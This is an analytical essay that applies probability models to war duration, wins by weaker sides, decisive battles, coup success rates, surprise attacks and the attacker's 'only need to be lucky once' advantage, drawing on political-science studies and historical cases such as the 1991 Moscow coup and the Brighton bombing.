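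In real wars, we are also unsure which army is better. Suppose one army looks stronger in each of many wars with five forts a side. In half of the wars it is stronger and wins 70% of battles, and in the other half the armies are equal. The army that looks stronger then wins 79% of the wars that last up to 25 battles, but only 57% of the longer ones. This is because a clearly better army usually wins quickly, so most of the long wars are between equals, and not because fighting for longer weakens it.

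Countries also surrender before they collapse. In Smith's model, they often do so once the war turns against them. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) adds negotiations to the random walk. Its model predicts that a dispute is less likely to lead to war if the previous war was long. The longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter the next is likely to be if the two sides do fight again. A natural explanation is that both sides learn how strong they are during a long war, so they have less to disagree about afterwards.

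### Do attackers do worse in longer wars?

*How Initiators End Their Wars?* (Slantchev, 2003) covers 104 wars between states, fought from 1816 to 1991 according to the version published in 2004. Half ended within 5.6 months, but a few very long wars raised the average to 14 months. The state that started the war won outright in 26 cases, made gains in 37, made concessions in 30 and was defeated in 11.

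Wars between evenly matched sides lasted longer, as the random walk predicts. Slantchev's estimates imply that, other things being equal, a war between armies of the same size lasts about three times as long as one between armies of extremely different sizes.

The states that started wars also did worse in wars that were expected to be long. One extra month of expected length had about the same effect as a drop of two percentage points in the attacker's share of the two sides' combined population. But Slantchev calculated expected length from conditions before the war, such as terrain and the balance of forces, so the result doesn't show that attackers did worse because they kept fighting. They may instead have chosen opponents who were hard to beat.

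A larger population helped a state win, but Slantchev found that the rate at which each side lost soldiers was a better guide to the outcome. Attackers tended to do badly when their relative losses were heavy, even if they had larger reserves, and to do well when their losses were light, even if they had smaller reserves. His model, which includes both factors, placed 61% of the wars in the correct category of the four. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 36% of the time.

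Democracies have also done worse in long wars. Nakao (2022), in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, counts 33 interstate wars fought by democracies from 1816 to 2007. They won 20 of the 26 that lasted less than 18 months, or 77%, and 3 of the 7 longer ones, or 43%. Seven long wars are too few to rule out chance. If length made no difference, a random seven of the 33 wars would include three or fewer victories about 10% of the time.

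The 18-month threshold comes from a 1998 study by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam. They found that democracies are more likely than autocracies to win at first, but become far more likely to quit after about 18 months. Nakao notes that this could be a selection effect, because democracies usually plan to win quickly and fight long wars only when that plan fails.

In his model, a democracy can lose confidence without losing a battle. Suppose it is 80% sure at the start that it is the stronger side, and that half of the battles will be indecisive if it is right, compared with 80% if it is wrong. After three indecisive battles in a row, its confidence should drop to 49%.

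The version published in 2025 discusses two other mechanisms. A democratic leader who has promised victory may suffer serious political damage by giving up early, and so may keep fighting a losing war. In that case, the prospect of defeat makes the war long. Alternatively, soldiers may become less willing to carry out their missions as hope of a quick victory fades, so a longer war makes defeat more likely. There are too few cases to tell which mechanism matters more.

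Military conditions such as strategy, terrain and the two sides' capabilities seem to influence how long a war lasts more than a country's form of government does. Bennett and Stam (1996) found this in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, and also found that surprise attacks had little effect on a war's length, on average.

### How often do much weaker sides win?

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) covers wars between very unequal opponents, including colonial and civil wars. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the ratio was still at least five to one. His later book of the same title covers 200 such wars from 1800 to 2003, and the weaker side won 28.5% of them.

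Multiplying population by number of soldiers makes the sides look more unequal than they are. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent has about ten times the power by this measure. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That is reasonable if the stronger side was trying to conquer its opponent, but it makes the weaker side's record look better than a count of outright victories would.

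Even so, the weaker side's share of victories has risen enormously.

| Period | Wars in the book | Weaker side won | Sides used opposite approaches (2001 article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the victories to strategy. A side using a *direct* approach tries to destroy or stop the enemy's armed forces, while a side using an *indirect* approach tries to break the enemy's will, for example through guerrilla warfare or by attacking civilians. The larger army can use its full strength if both sides fight pitched battles. But if the weaker side avoids battle, the larger army wastes much of that strength, and the war drags on until people in the stronger state tire of it.

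The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same kind of approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they took opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, at 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft argues that opposite approaches became more common after the Second World War because the great powers prepared for tank battles, while many insurgents copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China.

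However, this shift is too small to explain much of the trend. If the weaker side had won 24% of wars with the same approach and 63% of wars with opposite approaches in every period, the changing mix would have raised its share of victories from about 26% in the first period to 33% in the last. Its share actually rose from 12% to 51%. The two sides took opposite approaches in only about 22 of the roughly 170 wars in this part of the analysis, so most of the weaker sides' victories came in wars where both sides took the same approach.

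There is also a problem with how Arreguín-Toft classified bombing campaigns. He counted the bombing of civilian areas as an indirect attack if the stronger side continued after its own assessments cast serious doubt on whether the campaign was working. This makes failed campaigns more likely to be put in the category that his theory predicts will fail. Strategy probably matters a great deal in particular wars, but these numbers do not show that it caused the long-term trend. Nationalism, modern weapons and changes in the kinds of states that fought may all have contributed, and he discusses each as a rival explanation.

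*The State's Struggle to Master Asymmetrical Warfare*, an article in a student journal, compared the length and outcome of almost 200 unequal wars since 1817. It found that states' chance of victory differed little between short and medium-length wars, but fell by 31% in wars that lasted more than three years. The random-walk example suggests a reason to be careful with this result: a state that has not beaten a much smaller opponent after three years was probably in a harder war from the start.

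### When the army is larger than the stake

In 1975 the political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation. A small country resisting an invasion is often fighting for its survival, while a large one fighting far from home usually is not. Voters or rival politicians may therefore force the large country to withdraw while most of its army is intact.

A country's stake in the gambler's ruin model therefore depends on what its people will tolerate as well as on how many soldiers it has. Suppose a large country wins 55% of battles. If both sides can absorb 20 net defeats, it wins the war 98% of the time. If its government would withdraw after three net defeats while the enemy can still absorb 20, it wins only 46% of the time, even though it still wins 55% of battles.

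The Vietnam War shows why battles aren't always the right unit for measuring the stake. When American combat troops arrived in March 1965, the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. Arreguín-Toft writes that American forces were overwhelmingly successful in pitched battles against regular units. North Vietnam responded by moving more of its resources into the guerrilla war in the South. By January 1973 the United States still had soldiers but had run out of patience, and it ended its intervention without securing an independent, non-communist South Vietnam.

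In a war like this, the guerrillas can win by surviving until their opponent leaves. Suppose the stronger side has a 10% chance of destroying them each year. They have a 59% chance of surviving if it is willing to fight for five years, but only a 21% chance if it is willing to fight for fifteen. A longer war therefore favors the stronger side unless it loses patience and leaves.

Arreguín-Toft objects that a country's size is a poor guide to how much it cares about a war. Britain fought two tiny South African republics from 1899 to 1902 because its leaders thought that the route to India, and so the whole empire, depended on the outcome. American leaders had similar fears about Vietnam. These are good reasons not to predict a country's stake in a war from its size, but a large country may still have a small stake in some wars. Arreguín-Toft also points out that Mack's theory does not explain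 why some unequal wars end quickly.

### The wars that never happen

The weaker side's 28.5% covers only wars that were fought, so it doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen small country would beat a much larger one. A country with no hope of winning usually gives in before the fighting starts. In 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania without a war, so those three defeats don't appear in lists of wars.

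An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a hundred small countries face demands from much larger ones. Ninety would have a 5% chance of winning a war, and ten would have a 40% chance because they have mountains, good allies or unusually determined soldiers. The small countries would win 40% of recorded wars if only those ten fought, but 8.5% if all hundred did.

Strong states choose their wars too, which biases the records the other way. A government that expects a long guerrilla war may decide not to invade, and the records then omit a war that the weaker side might have won. The overall bias depends on which side can avoid war more easily. A small country under attack can surrender, but people who expect conquest to mean death or slavery may fight even if they have almost no chance of winning.

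Selection also makes wars hard to predict. If both sides could foresee the result, they could usually agree on a settlement that reflected it without fighting. The wars that occur are therefore more likely to be ones in which the governments disagreed about their chances. *War Is in the Error Term* suggests, by a related argument, that predictions of which crises will turn into wars may be little better than chance. Power could therefore strongly affect what countries get without fighting, even if the records show only a weak correlation between power and victory.

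### Do single battles decide wars?

Historians disagree about how much any one battle matters. In *The Allure of Battle*, Cathal Nolan attacks what he calls "decisive-battle thinking", the belief that history turns on a few hours or days of violence. The Daily Beast's *Do Even Famous Battles Ever Really Affect Wars Outcome* summarises his view that since the 17th century, single battles have rarely had lasting strategic effects in major wars, most of which ended when one side ran out of morale and materials.

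Governments nevertheless keep planning for short wars. Nolan told Boston University that a quick, decisive battle appeals to small nations that hope to defeat larger ones. He thinks these plans nearly always lead to long wars of exhaustion, because modern wars involve whole societies, which become more committed once they have lost lives and spent money.

Strachan (2026), in *How do wars end?*, largely agrees. He describes battles since the 18th century as steps toward exhaustion that only rarely ended a war. The Soviet Union lost three million men between June and December 1941 and kept fighting. Germany defeated France in 1940, but Britain fought on and finished the war on the winning side.

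Strachan thinks battles could settle more in the 18th century, when both sides accepted that the result conferred legal rights. Even then, Frederick the Great's victory at Leuthen in 1757 saved Prussia without ending the Seven Years War, which lasted until 1763. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) treats the importance of battles as varying with military conditions. It proposes that long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents are evidence that defence has the advantage, while short wars with decisive battles are evidence that attack does.

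Nolan's argument fits the two world wars better than wars in general. Half of the wars in Slantchev's data ended within six months, usually too soon to exhaust a whole society. According to the New York Journal of Books, Nolan also discusses Prussia's quick victories under Helmuth von Moltke, though Moltke thought the circumstances behind them were unlikely to recur.

Part of the dispute is about whether a "decisive" battle is one that ends a war or one that changes who eventually wins. The Battle of the Marne in September 1914 did not end the First World War, but Strachan argues that it saved France and committed Germany to a long war for which its economy was not equipped. If a German victory there would have won the war, the Marne was decisive in the second sense, even though it prolonged the fighting by four years.

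The Battle of Midway is a harder case. On the morning of 4 June 1942, American dive bombers fatally damaged three Japanese aircraft carriers within a few minutes, and a fourth later that day. These were four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. The Americans lost one carrier. The battle ended Japan's advantage at sea. A slightly different search pattern or a few minutes' delay might have reversed the result.

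It is much less clear that a Japanese victory at Midway would have changed who won the war. The United States commissioned more than a dozen large carriers over the next three years, far more than Japan could build. A review from the Hoover Institution compares Nolan's view to Stalin's remark in 1941 that the side producing the most motors would win. On that view, the Americans would probably still have won the war after losing at Midway, but a year or more later and with many more American deaths.

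Jutland, the largest naval battle of the First World War, could have mattered more than it did. Winston Churchill later wrote that Admiral John Jellicoe, the British commander, was the only man on either side who could lose the war in an afternoon. Britain depended on imported food and on its navy's control of the sea routes. If Jellicoe had lost most of his fleet, Germany might have broken the British blockade and imposed its own.

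At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, the British commander, Jellicoe, had 28 modern battleships against Germany's 16, but he had far more to lose than to gain. Britain already controlled the surface of the North Sea, so sinking the German fleet would have strengthened its position without winning the war on land. We would expect a favourite in that position to be cautious. When German destroyers launched torpedoes at his line, Jellicoe turned his ships away, and the German fleet escaped. Britain lost 14 ships to Germany's 11, but its blockade of Germany continued.

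## How predictable are coups and surprise attacks?

A coup d'état usually succeeds or fails within a day or two, whereas a country at war can lose a battle and fight on for years. The plotters already work for the state, most often as army officers, so they don't have to defeat it from outside. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take control of the rest from the government.

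In a coup, a few hundred soldiers may try to arrest the president and occupy the palace, the army headquarters and the main broadcaster. Everyone else with power, such as garrison commanders and police chiefs, then has to decide whom to obey. Most decide within hours, because anyone who backs the losing side risks prison or death.

Coup outcomes are more predictable than a coin toss, even though few events decide them and about half of all attempts succeed. The plotters' position in the state predicts the result fairly well, and the plotters choose when to start.

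### Battle or coordination game?

Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État* (2016; first published in 1968) treats a coup as a technical operation. Plotters have no time to hold troops in reserve or change a failing plan, as a general at war can, so they must settle every detail beforehand and use all their forces in what Luttwak calls a "single decisive engagement". Small teams leave their bases separately and strike many targets at once. The government has more soldiers overall, but the plotters outnumber the defenders at each target.

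The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks beliefs matter more than tactics. He describes a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where each person wants to do what the others are doing. An officer's choice therefore depends on what he expects other officers to do. Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political views had little to do with their choice and that they backed the side that seemed likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

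A small change can have a large effect in such a game. Suppose a capital has ten commanders. One will rebel on his own, a second will join once he sees one rebel, a third once he sees two, and so on, so all ten end up in revolt. If the second commander needs to see two rebels instead of one, nobody follows the first and the coup fails, even though the other nine commanders are as willing to rebel as before.

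A large army doesn't protect a government the way a long series of independent rounds protects a favourite. If every officer follows the first one to declare himself, and that officer has a 60% chance of backing the government, the government has a 60% chance of surviving, however many officers there are.

Luttwak, like Singh, treats a coup partly as a matter of persuasion. He calls guns an aid to persuasion and writes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. He also advises plotters to seize buildings that people associate with power, because this wins over those waiting to see which side is in control. In Ghana in 1966, rebels fought their way into the presidential residence although the president was abroad and the building had no important equipment. The two accounts differ more over broadcasting. Luttwak wants plotters to silence the government, while Singh thinks they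 should use the radio mainly to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded.

A false belief helped defeat a coup in Morocco in 1972. Four air force jets attacked King Hassan II's airliner as he flew home from France. According to an obituary quoted in Statecraft's *How to Stage a Coup*, the king took the radio himself and told the pilots to stop firing because the tyrant was dead. They broke off the attack and he landed safely. Aircraft then strafed the airport, but loyal troops protected him and soon arrested hundreds of people at the rebels' base.

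### Insiders and outsiders

Powell and Thyne published the standard list of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and still update it. They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, rechecked this list and divided the attempts by who led them. Elite officers are political insiders, such as defence ministers, heads of the armed forces and members of a ruling junta. Combat officers are outsiders, mostly of middle or low rank. The division depends on political position rather than rank alone, so 49 of the coups by combat officers included a general.

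| Source and group | Period | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, all | 1950–2017 | 477 | 48% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, elite officers | 1950–2017 | 191 | 76% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, combat officers | 1950–2017 | 286 | 29% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 54% |

The most recent totals come from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which includes a wider range of events. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate from 54% to 41%, and many other plots must have ended unrecorded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successful coups up to 2024 for Powell and Thyne's list, ten more than in the table.

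Someone who predicted that elite coups would succeed and combat officers' coups would fail would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who predicted that every coup would fail. Coups are therefore a good deal more predictable than their overall success rate suggests, at least when we know who is behind them.

In Singh's theory, a general can make a coup look like an accomplished fact because other officers are used to obeying him and expect their colleagues to obey him too, while a captain has to prove that he is winning. But elite officers may also succeed more often because they are more careful and start only when they already have promises of support. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the success rates.

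In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's presidential guard, detained the country's president. The army's leaders declared their support the next day, saying they wanted to avoid fighting within the armed forces.

On 29 August 2026 Tchiani faced a revolt himself. The rebels included junior officers and frontline soldiers who had suffered heavy losses against jihadists (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). They attacked an air base in the capital, then moved towards the palace and the national broadcaster (*Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt*, 2026). But the government kept control of television, which showed rebels surrendering to the presidential guard (allAfrica, *Sénégal*, 2026). Russian forces reportedly helped to suppress the revolt, so the beliefs of Niger's own officers weren't the only reason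 it failed.

Presidential guards seem to help rulers survive. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader. They were less likely to capture a leader who had created a guard to counterbalance the army. Luttwak recommends several rival forces, so that none has a monopoly. South Korea did the opposite in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations into one to improve coordination. Two years later the commander of the merged organisation, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power.

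### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and cut his telephone lines. The next morning they announced that a committee of eight was running the country. Its members included the vice-president, the prime minister, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have moved power from the central government to the republics. Tanks entered Moscow, and the committee took control of television. Given the usual success rate of insiders, the plotters were strong favourites.

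The committee's most damaging mistake was probably failing to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, by far the largest Soviet republic. KGB commandos were waiting near his country house on the morning of 19 August, but nobody ordered them to seize him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the coup, which gave officers who disliked the committee someone else to obey.

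The vice-president's hands shook at the committee's press conference that evening. The state news programme then showed Yeltsin on the tank, so millions of people learned from the committee's own broadcaster that the committee was not fully in control.

The committee could still have stormed the parliament and prepared to do so on the night of 20 August. In Orbach's summary of Singh's view, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side spread false reports that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the assault at the last moment. The troops left Moscow the next day.

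The three events were closely linked. If the commandos had arrested Yeltsin, he would not have given the broadcast speech on a tank, and tens of thousands of people probably would not have gathered around the parliament. The arrest was therefore the decisive event, and a few dozen men already in position could have made it. Other Russian politicians might still have organised resistance, but none had Yeltsin's authority.

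It is less clear that misinformation defeated the plotters. After the coup failed, officers of the KGB's commando unit said they had refused to storm the building, though by then they had good reason to say so. If they did refuse, the committee was right to doubt its troops and had less usable force than Singh's account implies.

Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but objects to his claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political leaders and occupied central Tokyo. For the first few hours, their sympathisers in the high command seemed to be winning. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Nobody important could go on supporting the rebels, because most Japanese considered the emperor divine. Similarly, German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 lost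 their support once people learned that he had survived their bomb. Both cases still fit a coordination game, because each officer could use shared beliefs about the emperor or Hitler to predict what the others would do.

### Winning the first day

A surprise attack on another country is like a coup in that the attacker prepares in secret and commits a large force at once. But the target is a whole state, which can often survive the first strike.

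| Attack | First day | Outcome of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on the Soviet Union, 22 June 1941 | Germany destroyed well over 1,000 aircraft | Germany surrendered in May 1945 |
| Japan on Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Japan sank or damaged eight battleships | Japan surrendered in 1945 |
| Israel on Egypt, 5 June 1967 | Israel destroyed about 300 aircraft | Israel won in six days |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 6 October 1973 | Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal | Israel had the military advantage when the fighting stopped, less than three weeks later |

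All four attacks went well on the first day, but only Israel's led to victory in the war. Egypt's army was in open desert and needed air cover immediately, but Egypt could not replace its aircraft within a week. The United States had years to recover from Pearl Harbor. Its aircraft carriers were at sea during the attack, and it returned six of the eight battleships to service. The Soviet Union lost far more than the United States did, but it had enough land, people and factories to keep fighting.

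In the gambler's ruin model, the effect of a surprise attack depends heavily on the victim's reserves. Suppose the attacker wins 45% of the battles after the first day and can absorb ten net defeats. If the defender can also absorb ten, the attacker has a 12% chance of winning the war without surprise. A first strike equivalent to eight net defeats for the defender raises this to 64%. If the defender can absorb 40, the same strike raises the attacker's chance only from 0.03% to 0.14%.

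Surprise was only one reason Israel won in 1967. Its pilots and ground forces were better trained than their opponents, and the CIA had predicted that Israel would win quickly whichever side struck first. The air strike probably sped up the victory and reduced Israel's losses rather than changing who won.

Israel's victory in 1967 did not settle the wider conflict. Egypt and Syria attacked six years later to recover the land they had lost. They did not win that war, but it helped bring about negotiations, and Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula under a peace treaty signed in 1979.

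### Why warnings fail

Surprise attacks usually work at first, even though the victim has often had plenty of warning. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts studies Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, three Arab-Israeli conflicts and other cases. He concludes that attacks surprise their victims because political leaders don't believe the warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to provide them. In 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed many reports that Germany was about to invade.

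Ignoring a warning can be reasonable, even if it looks like a mistake in hindsight. Suppose a government receives 20 warnings, of which one is true. If mobilising the army costs 1 billion dollars each time, responding to all of them costs 20 billion. If being caught unprepared would cost an extra 15 billion, the government does better to ignore them all, even though it will then be surprised. False alarms also make leaders more sceptical. Israel took expensive precautions in the spring of 1973 against an attack that didn't come, and it hesitated to mobilise in October.

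The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about Pearl Harbor in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the attack, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government. If he is right, better intelligence alone will not prevent such attacks. A government can gain more by making sure its forces could survive a surprise. After 1967, for example, Egypt spread out its aircraft and sheltered them in concrete hangars.

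The success rate of surprise attacks is also inflated, because attackers can call them off. The Japanese fleet had orders to turn back if the Americans discovered it early in its voyage. If it had turned back, Pearl Harbor would not appear in any list of surprise attacks.

### Choosing the moment

An attacker can choose when to strike, an advantage that neither side has in a tennis match or a World Series. In 1967, Israel's aircraft struck at about a quarter to eight in the morning, when Egypt's dawn patrols had landed and many of its commanders were on their way to work. A defence on alert 23 hours a day would be ready for about 96% of attacks made at random times, but an enemy who knows the schedule can always attack in the remaining hour.

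Plotters can gain a lot by waiting. Suppose their chance of success changes every month, depending on which units are in the capital and who commands them, and is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 60%. If they strike in a random month, they succeed 30% of the time. If they can see each month's chance and have a year to act, their best plan is to wait at first for a month with at least a 52% chance and accept lower chances as the year goes on. They then succeed 53% of the time.

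Waiting also gives the government time to discover the plot. If the risk of discovery is 10% a month, the plotters should act in the first month if their chance of success is above 38%, and their overall chance of success is 42%. This is still well above 30%, although the government is no weaker on average than before.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, uses the choice of moment to explain why about half of coups succeed. In his words, "Coups are launched, not drawn." Plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate measures how much risk they will accept rather than how strong governments are. If success is worth G to a plotter and failure costs him L, he should act once his chance of success exceeds

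L / (G + L).

When G and L are equal, plotters should act once their chance of success reaches 50%. A government that improves its security will face fewer coups, but those that still occur will succeed about as often as before. If the prize doubles in value, plotters should act at a 33% chance of success, which produces more coups and more failures. Luttwak likewise argues that corruption encourages coups, because whoever controls a corrupt state can become enormously rich.

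Insiders and outsiders differ widely around the average of one half, and the formula can account for that too. A defence minister already has power and wealth, so he has much to lose and relatively little to gain. He would wait for a 76% chance if failure were about three times as bad for him as success was good. A captain would act at 29% if success were about two and a half times as good for him as failure was bad. However, captains may instead overestimate their chances, which would produce the same figures.

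Plotters lose much of their advantage when they lose control of the timing. Luttwak expects the active phase of a coup to be practically over by the time the public wakes up. In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters planned to start at three in the morning, but they feared that the intelligence service had found out and moved the coup forward to the previous evening, when most people were still awake. They seized a major television station and announced that they had taken power, as Singh would have advised, but they failed to capture President Erdoğan. He appealed to the public by video call on a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

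Attackers also have to decide when to use a secret advantage that will probably work only once. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) analyses this choice for resources such as broken codes, double agents and new weapons. Using one may reveal it to the enemy, so it can be better to save it for a more important occasion. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an enemy saving an advantage looks the same as one without any. During the Second World War, Britain controlled Germany's spies in the country for years and let them send home a lot of accurate information. In 1944 it used them to convince Germany that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main invasion would come at Calais.

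## What changes when one side must win every round?

On 12 October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, with a time bomb in the Brighton hotel where she was staying. The explosion killed five people and badly damaged her bathroom, which she had left two minutes earlier, but she was unhurt. In a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA admitted that it had been unlucky that day but warned her that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would "have to be lucky always".

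The IRA was describing a contest under the one-success rule, in which one side needs to win only one round. But the Brighton plan had many steps that all had to work, so the IRA needed to be lucky several times in a row to succeed once.

### One success in many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

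1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Under the majority rule, an attacker that won only one round in 100 would lose the contest.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
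| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When each attack has a small chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds depends almost entirely on p × n, the average number of successes. A hundred attacks at 1% each and a thousand at 0.1% each both give a 63% chance of at least one success. To stay as safe as before, a defender who faces ten times as many attacks must make each one about ten times less likely to succeed.

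One successful attack may not be enough to win the wider conflict. The IRA wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland. It killed Lord Mountbatten, a relative of the Queen, in 1979, but British rule continued, and it might have continued even if the IRA had killed Thatcher.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they have to beat a particular defender. A criminal who attacks 300 companies, with a 1% chance against each, will probably break into at least one. But each company still has a 99% chance of keeping the criminal out.

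### Plans with many steps

To plant the Brighton bomb, Patrick Magee checked into the hotel under a false name, got a room on the sixth floor and hid the device behind the side panel of the bath. The bomb then had to stay undiscovered for 24 days and go off when Thatcher was close enough. Before she arrived, a police dog and its handler searched her suite and other rooms on the first floor but none on the floors above, so a wider search might have stopped the attack.

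The all-rounds rule also applies when the attacker is the one who must win every round, as when every step of a plan has to work. If the plan has m steps and each works with probability s, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability sᵐ. With 20 steps at 90% each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so an attacker who is a strong favourite at every step still fails about seven times out of eight.

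In a 20-step plan, raising each step's chance of working from 90% to 95% raises the chance that they all work from 12% to 36%. At 99% per step, it is 82%. An attacker can also look for a shorter plan, since five steps at 90% each all work 59% of the time.

An attacker who can start again after a failure needs only one successful attempt, so both formulas apply. With twenty independent attempts at the 20-step plan, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)²⁰, or about 92%. This assumes that a failure leaves the attacker no worse off and that the defender learns nothing from it.

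### What a failed attempt costs

If the defender has a 10% chance of catching the attacker after each failed attempt, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 20 attempts falls from 92% to 58%. If the defender's chance is 50%, the attacker's falls to 22%, because few attackers stay free long enough for more than two or three attempts.

In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure leads to capture with probability c, an attacker who never gives up eventually succeeds with probability

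p / (p + (1 − p)c).

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 10% risk of capture after each failure has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. Without the risk of capture, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

The IRA's claim that it needed to be lucky only once was more accurate for the organisation than for any of its bombers. Police matched a palm print on Magee's hotel registration card to one from an arrest in 1967. They caught him in Glasgow in June 1985 with four other IRA members who were preparing a series of bombings in British resorts. A list they found there led them to a bomb already hidden in a London hotel, and they made it safe. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* says that, from the IRA's point of view, the Brighton operation could be described as a bungled failure. But the IRA could replace the people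 it lost. In February 1991 it fired mortar bombs at Downing Street while Thatcher's successor, John Major, was meeting his ministers, though that attack also failed.

The defender can also learn from failed attacks. If each failure lets the defender cut the next attempt's chance of success by a fifth, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts at the 20-step plan succeeds is only 46%. The attacker may also learn, which would make later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones.

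As with other correlated rounds, extra attempts add little if they would all fail for the same reason. If there is a 50% chance that the defender has already fixed the weakness a plan relies on, the plan's chance of ever succeeding is at most 50%, however many times the attacker tries it.

Sometimes an attacker can repeat a single step instead of starting the whole plan again. A burglar who fails to pick a lock can try once more if nobody heard. Suppose each try at a step works with probability p, and the defender notices a failed try and stops the attack with probability d. The attacker's chance of eventually getting past the step is then p / (p + (1 − p)d), the same formula as before. With p at 90%, the results for a 20-step plan are:

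| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Attacker completes all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 0% | 100% |

If nobody is watching, failed attempts only waste time. A long plan is fragile mainly when mistakes are hard to undo or likely to attract attention.

### Where should a defender put its defences?

*From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes an imaginary island where each citizen builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its *weakest link*. The paper contrasts this with a ring of missile batteries firing at a single incoming missile, where one hit is enough, so only the *best shot* counts. Hirshleifer was studying how much people contribute to a shared good, but economists later applied both ideas to conflict.

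Derek Clark and Kai Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through only one. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the effort the two spend there. If the prize is worth V to the defender and A to the attacker, their efforts at every front end up in the ratio V to A, and the defender holds all n fronts with probability

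(V / (V + A))ⁿ.

The defender must also spend more as the number of fronts rises. With n fronts, fighting is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least n − 1 times as much to the defender as to the attacker. With two fronts and a prize worth the same to both sides, the defender holds both fronts a quarter of the time and spends as much as it can expect to gain. With ten fronts, the prize must be worth at least nine times as much to the defender, and at exactly nine times the defender still holds all ten only 35% of the time. If the prize is worth less than the minimum, the defender does best to surrender some of the time without spending anything.

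In this model the attacker spreads its effort evenly, because luck affects the result at every front and each extra unit of effort at a front adds less than the one before. Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson's *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* assumes instead that whoever commits more force to a target wins it for certain. The attacker then strikes a single network of targets, chosen at random, while the defender has to worry about every network. Most real conflicts probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions.

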